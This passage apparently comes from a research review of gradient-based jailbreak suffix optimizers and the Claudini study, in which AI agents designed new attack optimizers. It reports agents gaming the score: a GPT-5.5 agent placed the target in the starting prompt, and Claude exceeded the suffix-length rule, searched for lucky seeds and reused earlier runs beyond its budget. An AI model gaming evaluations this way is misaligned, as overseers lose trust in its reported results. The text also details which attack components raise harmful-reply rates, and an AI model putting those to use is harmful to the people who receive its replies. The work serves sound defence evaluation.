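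The ranking hardly changed when Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed only a third of the computation, and it agreed closely with a ranking on a different task, writing passages that fool a search system (rank correlation 0.94). At a thirtieth of the compute budget, agreement with the original ranking fell to 0.58. Methods that build a prompt from left to right did relatively well there because they make quick progress and then stop. Some stop before using a tenth of the full budget, so methods tested under the same limit can use different amounts of computation.

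Optimizers that reached lower losses also tended to elicit more harmful replies, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This supports using the loss to compare optimizers, but is weaker evidence about whether a particular low-loss suffix will work.

The ranking does not settle whether continuous relaxation is worse than coordinate search. The test included only two relaxations, GBDA and PEZ, and left out the newer PGD and ADC. Ben-Tov and Sharif also used one group of settings per method, usually from its original paper, and did not tune them for each model.

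### Which additions helped

In a second experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif kept the optimizer fixed and changed one other part of the attack at a time. They used MAC to optimize suffixes for 15 requests to Gemma 3 12B, then added each suffix to 100 other requests and scored the replies for harm.

Changing the loss made little difference. A margin loss and an extra term that directs the model's attention to the suffix both did slightly worse than the ordinary loss, and a term that pushes the model's activations away from refusal did slightly better. Taking the target text from a copy of the model with its refusals removed helped more, raising the median score to more than 1.5 times that of the ordinary attack.

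Huang and colleagues changed the loss and the target together, and on Gemma 3 most of the benefit comes from the target. They also measured transfer to other models, which could depend more on the loss.

Starting from a handwritten jailbreak more than doubled the median score but made the results much less consistent. Putting the request inside a long handwritten template worked best. Twenty exclamation marks scored 2% after a plain request and 72% inside the template, and optimizing the tokens added at most about six points. High success rates for random search with such templates may therefore come much more from the template than from the search.

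How much an addition helped also depended on how many requests the suffix had to work on. When each search used ten requests at once, the attention term raised the median to about 1.5 times that of the ordinary attack. With the better target text, the median was about 2.9 times as high. All these results come from one model, and the additions may rank differently on others.

### Why random targets isolate the optimizer

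In *Claudini*, researchers had AI agents write new optimizers, which then searched for the suffixes. Each agent started with the code and results of 33 published methods. It wrote a new optimizer, tested it, studied the results and planned the next one. The researchers stepped in only when an agent got stuck or began to exploit the scoring. The main agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agents' main task was to find 15 tokens that would make a model write 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contained no other request, and each search could use up to 10¹⁷ operations.

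An attack on a harmful request can succeed for reasons unrelated to its search. Once the model is forced to say "Sure", it may continue with the rest of the target, and a good template may overcome a refusal. When the target is a random sequence of tokens, the early tokens don't help predict the later ones, so the search has to make every token probable. Because the sequence has no meaning, nobody needs to judge whether the reply is harmful, and the model has not been specifically trained to refuse it.

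The researchers also know that a solution exists, because 15 tokens leave room for the 10 target tokens and a short instruction to repeat them. A high loss therefore means the search failed, as in the known-solution test Carlini and colleagues used in 2023.

This solution also allows a shortcut, which is to put the target into the starting prompt. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 began doing this within eight attempts. Its loss on new targets was only 0.04, but the agent had not improved the search, so the researchers excluded the result and told it not to use the trick.

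To make the published methods comparable, the researchers removed most parts specific to jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusal. A method can therefore do badly in this comparison and still be a good jailbreak attack. MAGIC, for example, had beaten GCG on harmful requests, but its average loss on random targets was 5.18, compared with 4.43 for GCG.

Gradients also looked more important when the targets were random. On Llama-2-7B, RAILS, which checks random swaps, had succeeded on nearly as many harmful requests as GCG. When the task was to make the same model output random tokens, RAILS had a loss of 11.11, compared with 4.15 for GCG. This is likely because many suffixes make an agreeing opening more probable but few help with an arbitrary sequence, so a random search would waste most of its checks.

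### Automatic tuning and the agents' methods

As a baseline, the researchers tuned 25 published methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings, using 100 trials for each method. The main agent had 100 trials in total, but it could change the algorithm as well as the settings.

On new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, the strongest published method had a loss of 4.02, which tuning reduced to 2.45. The agent's best method reached 0.26. If these losses are averages per token, as the published pseudocode suggests, the typical probability of each target token was about 2%, 9% and 77%, respectively.

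The advantage was smaller or absent on some other models. This wider comparison includes Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, on which the agent had not developed its methods, and gives slightly different figures for Qwen. Here, I-GCG is a method built on LSGM, a change to GCG's gradient explained below, not the I-GCG that Xu's and Xiao's groups tested.

| Optimizer | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Average |
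|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG with LSGM | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Agent's best | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

On Llama-2-7B, the agent's method did no better than plain GCG, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 trials on that model. On Gemma-2-2B, untuned ADC did better than the agent's method. The method's low average comes mainly from its results on Qwen and Llama-3.

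On this task, tuning the settings of GCG, the 2023 algorithm, helped almost as much as adding LSGM to untuned GCG, which gave the lowest average of all the published methods before tuning. Many reported gains over GCG may therefore come partly from comparing a carefully tuned new method with GCG at its default settings.

Tuning on one model can make a method worse on others. The researchers tuned only on Qwen. ADC's loss fell from 8.62 to 5.24 on that model but rose from 6.63 to 10.89 on Llama-2.

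### Relaxation with a rescaled gradient

The agent's best method combines ADC with LSGM. ADC narrows its blends of tokens as the model gets more of the target right, and LSGM alters the gradient. Li, Guo and colleagues introduced LSGM in 2024 as an addition to GCG. They adapted it from the skip gradient method, which other researchers had developed to make adversarial images transfer better between classifiers.

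LSGM uses the way a transformer's layers are connected. Each block of a layer computes an update f(h) from its input h and adds it to that input, so its output is h + f(h). In a version with one number, the gradient passing back through the block is multiplied by

1 + f′(h)

The 1 comes from the direct connection, which skips the computation in f. LSGM shrinks the other part with a factor γ between 0 and 1:

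1 + γf′(h)

Suppose f′ is 2 in each of three blocks. The ordinary gradient is multiplied by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and the path made only of direct connections contributes 1 of that 27. With γ = 0.5, the product is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 and that path still contributes 1, so its share rises from about 4% to 12.5%.

The rescaled gradient is no longer the true gradient of the loss, and it is unclear why following it should work better. GCG checks the true loss of each swap before accepting it, but ADC takes its steps without such a check. This may be why the agents chose a milder rescaling than the original.

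Adding LSGM to GCG had already lowered the loss on Qwen from 7.62 to 4.05. ADC alone did worse there than plain GCG, but improved greatly once the agent combined it with LSGM and tuned the result. The agent tried LSGM with PGD only once, getting a loss of 8.66, but made many attempts at tuning the ADC version. The failure with PGD is therefore weak evidence against using LSGM with other relaxations.

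A second agent, based on Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination and reached a loss of 0.24 on Qwen. Both agents had the same library of methods and could see that the strongest method in it used LSGM, which makes their agreement less surprising.

### Recombination and gaming the score

The researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm among the agents' programs. Most of the progress came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The family that produced the main agent's best method includes 46 versions that differ only in settings. The more original ideas were ways to continue a stalled search, such as replacing a few tokens at random.

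The agents did much better with access to earlier work. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on the development targets was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. Even then, it found and used a published method for speeding up GCG. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings, and its best loss was 6.03, compared with 1.06 with the library. The researchers suggest that their set-up may have discouraged new ideas, because an agent could test an idea only by running a complete attack. They treat the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

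The agents also gamed the score. In a separate run aimed at a safety classifier, Claude stopped finding real improvements after about 95 versions. It then made the suffix longer than the rules allowed and searched for lucky random seeds, which cut the loss from 1.19 to 0.60. It also started each run from the previous run's best suffix, which cut the loss to 0.03 because the search could build on far more computation than its official budget allowed. None of these tricks helped on new requests, so testing on held-out cases revealed the gaming.

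### From low loss to a successful attack

Held-out cases also exposed weaknesses in the published methods. I-GCG had a loss of only 0.02 on the request used for development in the classifier experiments, but an average loss of 0.91 on new requests and a success rate of 48%. An agent's method with a higher development loss, 0.13, reached 0.23 on new requests and succeeded 80% of the time. Among the five methods in this comparison, the order by loss on new requests matched the order by success exactly, while the order by development loss did not. (The success rates are not all certain, since an appendix gives 40% for a method that the main results list at 75%.)

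A fifth of the attacks failed even with an average loss of 0.23. A few requests can have high losses even when the average is low, and one improbable token early in the reply can lead the model to write something different.

Optimizers that the agents developed on random targets also outperformed the published ones on models trained to resist attacks. But these searches worked directly on token numbers and did not check that the tokens would stay the same when converted to text and back, so some results might not work when typed as a prompt.

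### Text attacks as a test of defences

Rando and colleagues argue that attacks and defences are harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. An image attack has a clear goal and a limit on how much each pixel may change. A harmful reply has no formal definition, so researchers often use another model to judge replies, and that model can be wrong or vulnerable to attack. A defence may also look strong because it uses a filter similar to the judge, or because it makes the model refuse too often. Commercial models can change without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

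Random targets and open models avoid most of these problems, but searching over tokens is still difficult. On images, PGD runs from different starting points had ended with similar losses, so a failed PGD attack was fairly good evidence that a model was robust. In *Claudini*, two searches with the same model and budget ended with losses of 4.02 and 0.26. A researcher who had only the weaker search could easily mistake its failure for robustness. This had already happened with R2D2, which resisted GCG but not ADC followed by GCG.

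In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also considered gradient attacks on text unreliable. They used such an attack on only one of the 12 defences they tested, so their judgement was based more on experience than on measurement.

The newer comparisons suggest that Rando and colleagues go too far in describing discrete optimization as close to random search. RAL matched GCG, but PAL beat RAL, and RAILS fell far behind GCG on random targets.

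Image defences were hard to evaluate too. Athalye and colleagues found that useless gradients made weak defences look strong, but once they worked around the faulty gradients, ordinary attacks broke most of the defences. Attacks on text may still need a better search method even when the gradients are sound.

Some researchers object that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model can refuse to give dangerous instructions in every context, whereas an image classifier must still label real cats as cats. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into harmless-looking questions, which makes it hard to define what the model must never write. Better token searches would not solve this problem, which affects safety evaluation generally.

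They recommend studying narrower problems with formal definitions, and forcing random tokens is such a problem. *Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least withstand attacks developed by AI agents. That would be a stricter test than running GCG with its default settings, but a defence could still pass because the agents' search was too weak. Random targets could help detect this. If a search cannot force the defended model to write a random string that the model would repeat on request, the search's failure to force a harmful reply is poor evidence that the defence works.
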